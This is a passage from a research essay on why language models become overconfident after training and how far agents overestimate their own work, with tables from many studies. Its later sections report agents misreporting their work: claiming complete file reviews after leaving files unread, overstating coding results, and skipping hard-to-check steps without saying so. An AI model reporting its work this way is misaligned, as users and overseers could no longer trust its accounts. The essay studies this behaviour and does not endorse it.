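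Skew is better understood as a tendency to assign high probabilities to whatever outcome the question names. On that reading, post-training strengthened the tendency in the Llama models and weakened it in the Qwen models. This is still evidence that post-training doesn't always raise the probabilities models state, but we can learn little from it about whether models expect things to go well.

It also provides no direct evidence about self-assessment, since every scenario concerned somebody else's success. Qwen3 4B, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested, shows why this distinction matters. The same post-training that lowered the probabilities it gave to events in other people's lives also raised its ECE for answers to factual questions from 0.45 to 0.65, mostly through overconfidence.

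Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that the families differ because their developers rewarded different things. Qwen's training gave weight to truthfulness, while Llama's emphasized helpfulness, which may favor confident answers. Repeating Leng and colleagues' experiment on the reward models that Alibaba and Meta used for these families would test this. If the hypothesis is right, only Meta's reward models should score a bad answer higher when a high confidence score is attached to it.

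## Why do models become overconfident even when only correctness is rewarded?

A reward model can favor a confident answer over a doubtful one, but the automatic check in RLVR looks only at whether the answer is right. If $y$ is the answer and $c$ the confidence stated with it, the reward is

$$r(y,c)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y \text{ is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial r}{\partial c}=0$$

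When only correctness is rewarded, a right answer earns 1 whether the model states 95% or 55% confidence, and a wrong one earns 0 either way, so stated confidence doesn't affect the reward. As *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) points out, a confident wrong guess earns the same as declining to answer. If overconfidence came only from rewards for looking competent, this kind of training should not change stated confidence.

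It doesn't. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model never stated a confidence during training. The researchers asked for one only at test time, on questions of the same kind and on six unrelated sets. Adding accuracy to calibration error, as before, gives an estimate of average confidence:

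| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | Estimated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind, before RLVR | 39.7% | 0.53 | 93% |
| Same kind, after RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 100% |
| Six other sets, before RLVR | 53.3% | 0.40 | 93% |
| Six other sets, after RLVR | 53.9% | 0.46 | 100% |

After training, the AUROC was 0.50 and the Brier score equaled the error rate, which is what a model would get by stating 100% confidence every time. On the six other datasets, the model's accuracy stayed about the same, but its confidence rose. This increase can't have come from rewarding high confidence numbers, because the model didn't state any during training.

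### Training concentrates probability on fewer answers

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, tends to keep its probabilities accurate. The model's loss is higher when it gave less probability to the text that came next, and this loss is a proper scoring rule. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a model gave its likelier texts too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the loss. The paper also reproduces OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports good calibration in nearly all the pretrained models it tested when they answered without reasoning first. They were underconfident when they reasoned first, so a rise in confidence during later training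 could at first improve their calibration.

RLVR has no such loss. If a model gets a training question right on 60% of attempts, it can earn more only by giving the right answer more often, and it earns the most by always giving it. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, call this mode collapse and state that the best policy puts all its probability on a single response. That is too strong, because a model that varied its wording among several correct responses would earn just as much. But where only one final answer is correct, the model must always give that answer to earn the most reward. This certainty is harmless on the training question, but it causes errors if the model is just as certain on a similar question with a different answer.

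Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on AIME 2024, an American competition. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its calibration error from overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though training improves accuracy. In reporting this result, they don't specify whether the model stated these confidences or they computed them from token probabilities.

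An experiment that altered the concentration directly gives better evidence of cause. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares training runs that had the same correctness reward, some with a small extra term that encouraged or discouraged entropy. Overconfidence was worst when the term discouraged entropy, milder without the term, and milder still when the term encouraged entropy, decreasing as the encouragement grew. The term changed how overconfident the model became without changing what it could gain by looking sure.

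Kadavath and colleagues had seen something similar in a model trained with RLHF. It appeared badly miscalibrated, but raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tests. Raising the temperature flattens the model's probabilities without changing their order, so at 2.5 a 95% probability on one of two options becomes 76%. A single correction would not have worked so widely if training had mixed up which answers the model was more confident in.

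Models also generate their stated confidence as text, so the same concentration could affect it. Qwen2.5-7B already wrote high numbers before training, and a model that increasingly picks its most common response would write them more consistently. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that after RLVR, models' stated confidences cluster on the same few values for right and wrong answers. This fits the explanation, which Damani and colleagues did not test.

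### Confident wording spreads along with correct answers

Because RLVR reinforces the whole text of a correct response, it will favor sounding sure if correct responses tend to sound surer than wrong ones. The earlier formula for the ideal end point of training, $\pi^*(x)\propto\pi_0(x)e^{r(x)/\beta}$, shows how much. As the penalty $\beta$ weakens, average stated confidence changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[c]}{d(1/\beta)}=\operatorname{Cov}(c,r)$$

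The covariance can be positive even when the reward slope is zero, because confident responses are more often right. The slope excludes this effect because it compares responses that differ only in stated confidence.

Suppose that on a certain kind of question a model states 90% confidence in half its responses, and 60% of those are correct. In the other half it states 50% confidence, and 30% are correct. Its average confidence is 70% and its accuracy is 45%. If training makes correct responses ten times as probable relative to wrong ones, the model will state 90% confidence in 63% of its responses, and its average confidence will rise to 75%.

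But its accuracy on these questions will be 89%, so it will have become underconfident. In the formula, accuracy rises at the rate $\operatorname{Var}(r)$, which is never less than the covariance when confidence lies between 0 and 1. Spreading confident wording therefore can't make a model more overconfident on the questions it learns from. It can on new questions, if the model keeps the wording but not the gain in accuracy. With confidence at 75% and accuracy still at 45%, the model would overestimate itself by 30 percentage points instead of 25. Ma and colleagues use the same covariance to argue that accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model, but their calculation includes only the rise in confidence, not the rise in accuracy.

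Some evidence suggests that models are more certain in correct responses than in wrong responses to the same question. *ACPO* (2026) compares correct and wrong solutions to the same competition problems. Entropy was similar in both until the mistake in the wrong solution, after which the wrong solution's entropy rose. Since RLVR penalizes the entire wrong solution, much of the penalty may fall on the uncertain text after the mistake instead of on the mistake itself. However, higher entropy doesn't necessarily mean more hesitant wording, and the comparison doesn't show that training removed expressions of doubt.

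### Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

When only correctness is rewarded, the confidence number a model writes beside its answer doesn't affect its reward, but saying "I don't know" instead of answering can. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that abstaining is never the best choice when a right answer earns 1 and both wrong answers and "I don't know" earn 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, which is more than abstaining earns. This reward also discourages vague answers. If a model is asked for a birthday and says "sometime in autumn", it gets no credit even if that is true, while a specific date might be right.

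Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. Developers choose between models partly by their benchmark scores, so the incentive to guess can affect which models they release as well as how they train them. To measure this incentive, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models of the time answer 4,326 short factual questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, the reported scores imply that this reduced wrong answers from 28% to 9% of the total, but also reduced correct answers from 71% to 61%. The more reliable system would therefore have scored lower on a leaderboard that gives no credit for abstaining.

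Changing the reward changes this behavior. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a training method that gives the same reward for admitting uncertainty as for answering correctly. After this training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55% of questions about obscure facts, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22% to 40%. The model could already tell, at least roughly, which questions it would get wrong.

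This incentive explains why a model bluffs instead of abstaining, but not why it would claim 95% confidence in the bluff. It could guess and state 10% without losing any reward. The incentive also doesn't show that bluffing is strategic, because training may simply leave a habit of always answering. When Kalai and colleagues told the four models that abstaining would earn three-quarters as much as a right answer, all of them still guessed so often that they scored lower than they would have by never answering.

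### Supervised fine-tuning compared with RLVR

If RLVR itself causes overconfidence, a different way of training on the same examples should cause less. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared it with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the correct answers directly. They used three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and two tasks. One was multiple-choice questions about common sense, and the other was judging whether a user's request was safe. Each model trained on 500 examples of one task, and the researchers then tested it on more questions from the same source and on a second set it had not trained on. These are averages over the three models:

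| Test | Accuracy: start / supervised / RLVR | ECE: start / supervised / RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense, same source | 75% / 76% / 80% | 0.23 / 0.07 / 0.19 |
| Common sense, new source | 86% / 87% / 91% | 0.12 / 0.05 / 0.08 |
| Safety, same source | 79% / 86% / 89% | 0.19 / 0.04 / 0.11 |
| Safety, new source | 80% / 83% / 85% | 0.19 / 0.09 / 0.15 |

RLVR produced more accurate but much less well calibrated models than supervised fine-tuning did. The models were already extremely overconfident before RLVR, so although the paper's abstract describes RLVR as producing extremely overconfident models, the results show only that it failed to correct their overconfidence. RLVR lowered the calibration error in all 12 comparisons, because accuracy improved while estimated average confidence stayed between about 97% and 100%.

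Yaldiz and colleagues measured the probability of the token that gives the decision, such as "B" or "Safe", rather than stated confidence. The models trained with RLVR reasoned before deciding, and once a model has written an argument for B, "B" is almost certain to come next, whether or not the argument is sound. When the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another example that had led to the opposite decision, the model switched its decision in 92% to 100% of cases and again gave the new one a probability close to 1. The token probability therefore reflected how clearly the reasoning pointed to a decision rather than how likely the decision was to be right.

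It also explains why RLVR couldn't help. The researchers sampled 64 responses to each question from the starting models, and in about 95% or more of them the decision had a probability above 0.99. Training therefore had almost no uncertain decisions to reinforce. The supervised models gave their decisions without reasoning, so some of their better calibration may come from skipping the reasoning rather than from supervised training.

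The same model could give its decision a token probability of 0.99 and, if asked, state a confidence of 60%. The study therefore provides little evidence about self-assessment in the sense used here. The two measures did differ in the model that Damani and colleagues trained. On questions like those in training, its stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all, while the token probability of its answers did so fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72.

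### An algorithm that exaggerates probabilities

Even a reward that favors accurate probabilities can produce overconfidence if the training algorithm distorts it. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict chance outcomes. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome, which is a proper scoring rule. They compared three algorithms that reinforce responses with above-average reward. PPO estimates the average with a second network trained to predict the reward. RLOO ("leave one out") uses the average reward of the other responses to the same question. GRPO, the method used for DeepSeek-R1, subtracts the average reward of all the responses to the question, then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards.

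They used a simulation with 20 kinds of event, then had Qwen3-4B predict whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a cell:

| Algorithm | ECE, simulation | ECE, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

In the simulation, GRPO pushed the prediction to 99% for every event with a true probability above 50% and to 1% for every event below it. Removing the division eliminated this overconfidence.

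Consider an event that happens 70% of the time, and a group of two responses that predict 70% and 80%. If the event happens, the 80% prediction earns 0.134 more. If it doesn't, the 80% prediction earns 0.405 less. The average difference is

$$0.7\times 0.134-0.3\times 0.405\approx -0.028$$

so training should favor the accurate 70%. But dividing by the standard deviation makes the two rewards in each group +1 and −1, however far apart they were. The 80% prediction now gets +1 seven times in ten and −1 three times in ten, an average of +0.4, and training favors it. The same happens when 80% competes with 90%, and 90% with 99%. The division has removed the information that being confidently wrong costs more than being confidently right gains.

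For larger groups, Bereket and Leskovec show that the average advantage of a prediction $\hat p$ is approximately

$$p\,\frac{r(\hat p,1)-\mu_1}{\sigma_1}+(1-p)\,\frac{r(\hat p,0)-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

where $p$ is the true probability, $r(\hat p,1)$ and $r(\hat p,0)$ are the rewards if the event does and doesn't happen, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards in each case. When predictions are spread evenly from 1% to 99%, the two standard deviations are equal and the division does no harm. Once predictions gather around 70%, rewards vary more when the event fails to happen, so $\sigma_0$ exceeds $\sigma_1$ and the penalty for overconfidence counts for less. As predictions rise, the imbalance grows. *AlphaBet* (2026) adds that with more than two possible outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between outcomes.

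This is close to the opposite of motivated overconfidence. In the gene experiments, the GRPO model's reward on held-out questions began to fall early in training, so its exaggerated predictions were lowering its reward. The bias also pushes predictions toward both extremes, not just toward success. A model trained this way to predict its own success would state 99% on tasks it completes 70% of the time and 1% on tasks it completes 30% of the time. This is overprecision, and on hard tasks it would look like extreme modesty. The bias also can't explain the overconfidence of the model of Damani and colleagues, which predicted no probabilities during training. When the reward is 1 or 0 for a fixed correct answer, the division changes how much each question counts, but not which response to it earns more.

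### When reasoning models are better calibrated

Some evidence suggests, however, that training models to reason can improve their calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six models trained to reason at length with ordinary versions of the same underlying models. Each model stated its confidence in words and as a range, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B and a reasoning version had similar accuracy (72% and 73%), but the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.129 for the ordinary version and 0.042 for the reasoning one. More than 80% of the time, the ordinary version chose one of just two confidence ranges, around 85% or 95%.

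Yoon and colleagues attribute reasoning models' better calibration to their reasoning. The models' stated confidence became more accurate as they considered alternatives, checked their work and went back over earlier steps. Removing these behaviors made calibration worse. Ordinary models improved without further training when the researchers gave them examples of such reasoning to imitate. Qwen3, which can answer with or without extended reasoning, was better calibrated with it.

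These results don't contradict those of Damani and colleagues, because the two studies made different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues compared finished models with different training histories, and the ordinary versions had also been post-trained. At least one of the reasoning models, R1-Distill-Qwen, was trained by imitating another model's reasoning rather than by reinforcement learning. Their study shows that thinking longer before stating a confidence helps, but it doesn't show that rewarding correctness helps. Damani and colleagues compared one model before and after RLVR, and its responses after training were short.

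Damani and colleagues also asked their trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence. On the six unrelated sets of questions, this lowered its ECE from 0.46 to 0.39, about the same as before training. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve calibration by teaching a model to reason more carefully, which gives it better evidence about its answer, but it can also worsen calibration by making the model commit more firmly to whatever it concludes. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the model, the task and how much the model thinks before it answers.

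A rise in confidence after reinforcement learning is not, by itself, evidence of motivation, since it can happen when stating high confidence earns no reward, and even when it reduces reward. Comparing a model before and after training can't separate such side effects of training from the effect of a reward that increases with stated confidence. Changing only the reward model, as Leng and colleagues did, comes closer to separating them.

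## How far do current models overestimate their own work?

Recent agents often overestimate their work by 20 percentage points or more. Some studies ask an agent to predict its success, such as a 70% chance that its patch will pass the tests, and compare many of these predictions with the actual success rate. Others check an agent's completion claims, such as "I reviewed every file", against the record of what it did. None of these studies varied what a model could gain from a favorable answer, so they do not show why models overestimate their work. Their details can still make a wish to look successful a more or less plausible explanation.

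### Scores and forecasts from newer agents

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rebuild programs from a compiled copy and its documentation, without internet access. Each agent had to rate its work from 0 to 100 before it stopped, and hidden tests then measured how much of the program worked. Opus passed 65% of the tests on average and GPT-5.5 passed 61%. Both overrated themselves by about 20 points, often giving scores near 80 whether the program worked well or badly. Some of this gap may come from the wording of the request, which described the score as "estimated from your own sense of effort" and did not define it as the share of tests passed.

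The same researchers asked agents how long tasks would take. Newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, mostly gave estimates that were too long. GPT-5.5 predicted an average of 72 minutes for programs that it rebuilt in 17.5. People usually underestimate instead, an error known as the planning fallacy. A model that wanted to look capable would presumably promise fast work. The overestimates of time and quality make more sense if a model that knows little about its own performance falls back on a typical number, such as an hour and a half for a programming job or 80 out of 100 for its quality. This is only weak evidence against wishful overconfidence, since a long estimate could also make an agent look thorough.

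Models seem to know little about themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict their own behavior on sets of test questions. The correlation between prediction and behavior was only 0.24 when a model saw the exact questions, and 0.19 when it saw a record of its past behavior. A different model that read the same record predicted the first model's behavior better, with a correlation of 0.28. The models were predicting their behavior rather than their success, but the results suggest that a model has little private information it could use to correct a poor estimate.

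For predictions made before any work starts, the newest figures come from *Blind Spots*. Its tasks require an agent to work through typed commands, for example to configure a server or repair a program. The researchers compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models, with two much smaller ones, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B. Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training for this kind of work. Each model attempted every task 32 times. Adding the published gaps to the success rates gives the average predictions:

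| Model | Success, TBLite | Predicted, TBLite | Success, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Predicted, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

The gaps run from 13 to 41 points, and each is two or three points larger on the harder benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1. Part of each gap could come from the drift toward a usual score that made the student overrate herself on hard quizzes. If $k$ is the share of a change in difficulty that the estimates pick up, $m$ the usual success rate and $s$ the actual one, this drift produces a gap of

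$$(1-k)(m-s)$$

Qwen's success rate was 20 points lower on the harder benchmark and its predictions were about 17 points lower, so $k$ is about 0.85. For the drift to explain the whole 38-point gap on TBLite, Qwen's usual success rate would have to be about 300%. The figures for the other two models are also impossible. The calculation is rough because it assumes that estimates follow difficulty as closely within a benchmark as between the two benchmarks. But most of the gap appears to be a general upward shift, which could come from either a habit of writing high numbers or a wish.

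The extra training that turned Qwen into Tmax did not increase this shift. On TBLite, it raised the success rate by 13 points, while the average prediction fell by three.

The accuracy of the estimates varies by model and task. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. On another, Qwen predicted a reasonable 18% chance and succeeded once in 32 attempts. But the work looked plausible, and Qwen later rated 31 of the attempts as successes.

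### How estimates change with what the model sees

Kaddour and colleagues collected estimates at more stages, using 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. An average solution changed 107 lines of code across four files. Separate copies of the same model made the estimates. These are the averages for three models that their developers have since replaced:

| Model | Actual success | Before the work | A quarter done | Half done | Three-quarters done | Finished patch | Finished patch, told to find bugs |
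|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Confidence fell as the work went on, then jumped when a new copy was shown only the finished patch. Claude's rose from 17%, the only underestimate in the table, to 61%. Work in progress includes false starts and unfinished code, while a finished patch looks tidy. Neither view helped much in judging quality, because confidence fell about as far on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. The estimates seem to follow how the work looks at the time, which can happen without wishful thinking.

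Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 points. If the reviewers had found real faults, their estimates should have fallen further on failed patches than on successful ones. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed patches and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8, but with so few tasks neither difference is statistically significant. GPT's fell by 12 and 11 points, so looking for bugs lowered its estimates without making them more informative.

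The GPT result might be a response to incentives, but the comparison can't separate a change in incentives from a change in how the model worked. A reviewer told to find problems may give the patch a low number because that seems to be what the user wants. The new instruction also changed the task, and the bug-hunting reviewers took nearly twice as many steps as the others.

A more direct sign of self-interest would be a model that favors its own patches. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks by having GPT and Gemini each review patches from both models:

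| Reviewer | GPT's patches | Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini | 91% | 72% |

Both reviewers seem to have thought GPT's patches were better, which is a simpler reading than the paper's conclusion that GPT preferred its own work and Gemini preferred its rival's. They were probably right, since GPT succeeded on 35% of the full set of tasks and Gemini on 22%. On average, the two reviewers gave their own patches 73% and the other model's patches 71%. Any general favoritism was therefore about two points, far too little to explain overestimates of 40 or 50 points.

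However, the reviewers were fresh copies that had not written the patches, so the comparison would miss a bias that appears only when a model treats the work as its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found such an effect when they presented short answers as the model's own.

### Agents that judge themselves as they work

Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent itself, after every tool call, on 499 tasks from an easier benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. All the Claude Sonnet models in the study became more overconfident as they worked. Of the ten models tested, only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet result is the opposite of what happened when copies of Claude watched another copy work, so an agent may judge its own work more generously. The contrast can't settle this because the two studies used different models, tasks and instructions, but showing the same unfinished work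 to the agent and to an observer would.

Barkan and colleagues also told their agents that they were being judged on the accuracy of their estimates, not on their success at the tasks. An agent that believed this had nothing to gain by exaggerating. The agents were still overconfident, which is some evidence that they were not exaggerating deliberately, though training could have made overconfidence a habit.

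In an experiment with one-dollar coding contracts, each model received nine offers in a row. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them on average. After each accepted contract, the model was told whether it had succeeded. At the ninth contract, all the models still predicted success more than half the time. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered them a little and became much more selective, accepting about half the contracts from the fifth onward. This feedback should correct overconfidence that comes from simple ignorance, but a model that doesn't adjust may just be bad at learning from a few examples.

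The models' decisions suggest that they acted on their estimates. For each model and each running total of profit, Barkan and colleagues looked for a threshold estimate above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. These thresholds predicted nearly all the decisions.

The level of the thresholds complicates this. Accepting a contract with probability of success $p$ earns an average of

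$$p\times 1-(1-p)\times 1=2p-1$$

dollars, so a model that is indifferent to risk should accept whenever $p$ is above 50%. The models required more than that, which the researchers interpreted as dislike of risk. But suppose a model accepts only when it writes at least 70%. It may be cautious, or it may write 70% when its internal estimate is 50% and act on the lower figure. Both would produce the same decisions. The instructions also told models to decline any contract they were not confident about. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that models prefer the contracts they rate more highly, and weaker evidence that they believe the actual numbers.

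### People and chatbots afterwards

Psychologists have put people and chatbots through the same tests. In five studies, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, asked both how many answers they had got right, or would get right. This is the kind of total-score question that Moore and Healy recommended. In three of the studies, participants estimated their score both before and after the main round. Two of these were a game of identifying 20 hand-drawn sketches and a trivia quiz with 22 questions:

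| Task | Participant | Correct | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| Sketches | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Sketches | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Trivia | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| Trivia | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| Trivia | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| Trivia | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
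| Trivia | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |

Gemini identified about one of 20 sketches and afterwards estimated that it had identified 14. Bittel writes in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the research, that only the people seemed able to adjust their expectations after the task. But in the full results, Claude Haiku also lowered its estimates in both studies it took part in, and became more accurate each time. People lowered theirs in all three studies, which helped when they had started too high but made them underestimate their trivia scores.

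ChatGPT and Gemini raised their estimates every time. The chatbots had rated their confidence in each answer as they went along, and they may have added up ratings that were already too high. Gemini may also have been unable to tell how badly it was reading the drawings. A wish to defend finished work could also explain the increases, but these explanations are simpler.

Two other findings point toward ordinary error. ChatGPT was most overconfident about the same sketches as people were, with a correlation of 0.91 across the 20 words, so much of the variation came from the drawings. Claude Sonnet underestimated its trivia score both before and after the quiz, which would be surprising if training had given every chatbot a strong wish to look competent. However, the models in these studies date from 2023 to early 2025, and later training may have had different effects.

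### Claims to have finished

An agent is less likely to be honestly mistaken when it claims to have completed a task than when it makes a prediction, because its own record usually shows whether the claim is true. Smyth and colleagues designed OverclaimBench around this difference. They gave twelve models five file-review jobs, such as checking mathematical proofs or deciding whether payment software was ready for release. Each collection of files was small enough for the model to take in at once, and the instructions asked the model to explain what its review had covered.

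The researchers then searched the record of each run for text from every file. They counted a file as read if a single line unique to it had appeared. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, and 80.4% of the reports on those incomplete reviews misled the user by hiding or denying the gap. These are the results for some of the models, where the last three columns are shares of the incomplete reviews:

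| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| All twelve models | 68% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Agents that falsely claimed to have done a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

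Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read almost all of it. If the agents were losing track of which files they had opened, those that had skipped nearly everything should have claimed a complete review less often, since such a large gap is hard to overlook. The result fits a habit of announcing completion, or a wish to appear finished, better than it fits forgetting.

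Poor information may play a larger part when agents share the work. In a further 1,200 runs with six models, the researchers either required or prohibited the use of subagents, which are extra copies that handle part of a job. Requiring subagents led to more complete reviews, but when a review was still incomplete, the Claude models' reports on it were misleading more often. An agent that relies on its subagents' summaries may not know what those summaries left out.

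The best evidence about cause is OpenAI's explanation, cited by Smyth and colleagues, of why an older model, o3, made false claims about its own actions. OpenAI blamed graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. It reported reducing the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. If that account is right, reward caused some false claims, though it could have created a habit rather than a motive that responds to the situation. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out after OpenAI introduced this training, but 94% of their reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

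These rates apply to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues developed the jobs by trying them on Claude Opus, and simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behavior, so their 68% figure is a poor guide to how often agents leave ordinary work unfinished.

### Reports from everyday programming

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied conversations between developers and agents doing real work. They took 435 reports, each from a different randomly chosen session, and checked the claims against the record up to that point. In 37% of the reports, the record contradicted or did not support at least one claim. One agent reported building a list with "infinite scroll", but the user had to press a button to load more entries.

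Yang and colleagues also classified 339 false claims by type, using a different sample in which a user had challenged each claim and the agent had admitted the problem. Of these claims, 69% overstated the success of the work. Typically the agent had done some real work but claimed too much for it. In one case it merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong place. In another, it tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real service and said the plugin should start normally, but the plugin froze as soon as the user tried it. Users had to send an average of 4.3 more messages to get such a problem fixed.

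The sample behind the 69% figure can't show whether agents' errors lean toward overstating success, as wishful thinking would predict. Users notice when something reported as working is broken, but they have much less reason to complain when an agent undersells work that turns out well. A fair test would count both overstated and understated success in randomly chosen reports. Some of the errors also look like ordinary mistakes. For example, one agent told a user that new code would create missing database tables, but the code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. The agent discovered this only when it looked again after a complaint.

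### What agents admit when asked

In the Redwood Research post on apparent-success-seeking, Greenblatt writes that models which had announced success typically said at once, when asked, that they had not completed the full instructions. The model that admitted to Greenblatt that it had not made a change it had reported fits this pattern. As the database case shows, a model may have rechecked its work before making such an admission.

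Greenblatt also noticed that the models tended to skip the parts of a task that were harder to get right and harder for a program to check. Forgetfulness should affect easy parts as well. Greenblatt guesses that training rewarded models for avoiding steps where they might visibly fail, and for not mentioning that they had skipped them. The pattern could also arise without such rewards, since a model that can do only a limited amount of work may put off the hardest parts and never reach them.

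The models' candor depended on who raised the problem. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, the models often made excuses, such as calling it a documented limitation or something to leave for later. When a human user merely hinted that something was missing, the models were much more willing to deal with it. A fixed belief that the work was complete would not by itself explain this difference. But the models may have learned to treat a user's remark as an instruction and a reviewer's as advice, in which case the difference would reflect whose requests they follow rather than what they hope to gain.

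## What experiment would show that a model's overconfidence is motivated?

A model may give a failed patch an 85% chance of success because of poor information, a trained habit, a strategic report or a shifted belief. These explanations make different predictions when an experimenter changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed. Five comparisons are practical with current models:

| Comparison | Poor information | Trained habit | Strategic report | Shifted belief |
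|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stake in the outcome, for the model's own work and for a random draw | Stake has no effect | Stake has no effect | No effect unless the high number itself pays | Estimates rise with the stake |
| The same work shown as the model's own or as another's | No gap, except where authorship is real evidence | A gap that ignores the stakes | A gap when praising its own work pays | A gap that grows with the stake and affects bets |
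| Copies trained with positive, zero and negative reward slopes | Copies agree | Copies differ, whatever they expect to earn now | Copies differ where they expect reward, but bet alike | Copies differ in estimates and in bets |
| Good and bad news of equal strength | Equal changes in the log odds | A drift back to the usual number | Bad news discounted in the number but not in bets | Bad news discounted in both |
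| Stated confidence against bets and activations | All agree and all are mistaken | The number is too high at any stake | The number is too high when that pays | All rise with the stake |

The first comparison cannot distinguish poor information from a trained habit as the cause of overconfidence. Each explanation predicts a different result in the other four, but confounds can produce some of the same results, so a convincing study would combine at least two comparisons.

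### Crossing a stake with the model's own performance

Heger and Papageorge's jar experiment adapts easily to models. Researchers would collect tasks that a model solves half the time, and an equal number of computerized draws with a stated 50% chance of success. They would ask the model for the probability of success on each, once with nothing at stake and once when success would bring something the model has reason to want. The model should finish each task before it learns about the stake. Otherwise the stake might make it work harder, which would justify a higher estimate.

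The stake depends on the outcome, not on the confidence the model reports. A model that inflates its reports only to earn reward would gain nothing by reporting higher confidence, so a rise would suggest that the model's belief had shifted. A second version could reward high reported confidence directly, which should also raise the reports of a model that inflates them for reward.

Suppose the average estimates, in percent, are as follows. The numbers are invented, and the true chance of success is 50% in every cell.

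| | Nothing at stake | Stake in success |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 50 | 54 |
| Model's own work | 60 | 68 |

Three quantities describe the table:

$$\text{optimism}=54-50=4$$

$$\text{overconfidence}=60-50=10$$

$$\text{interaction}=(68-60)-(54-50)=4$$

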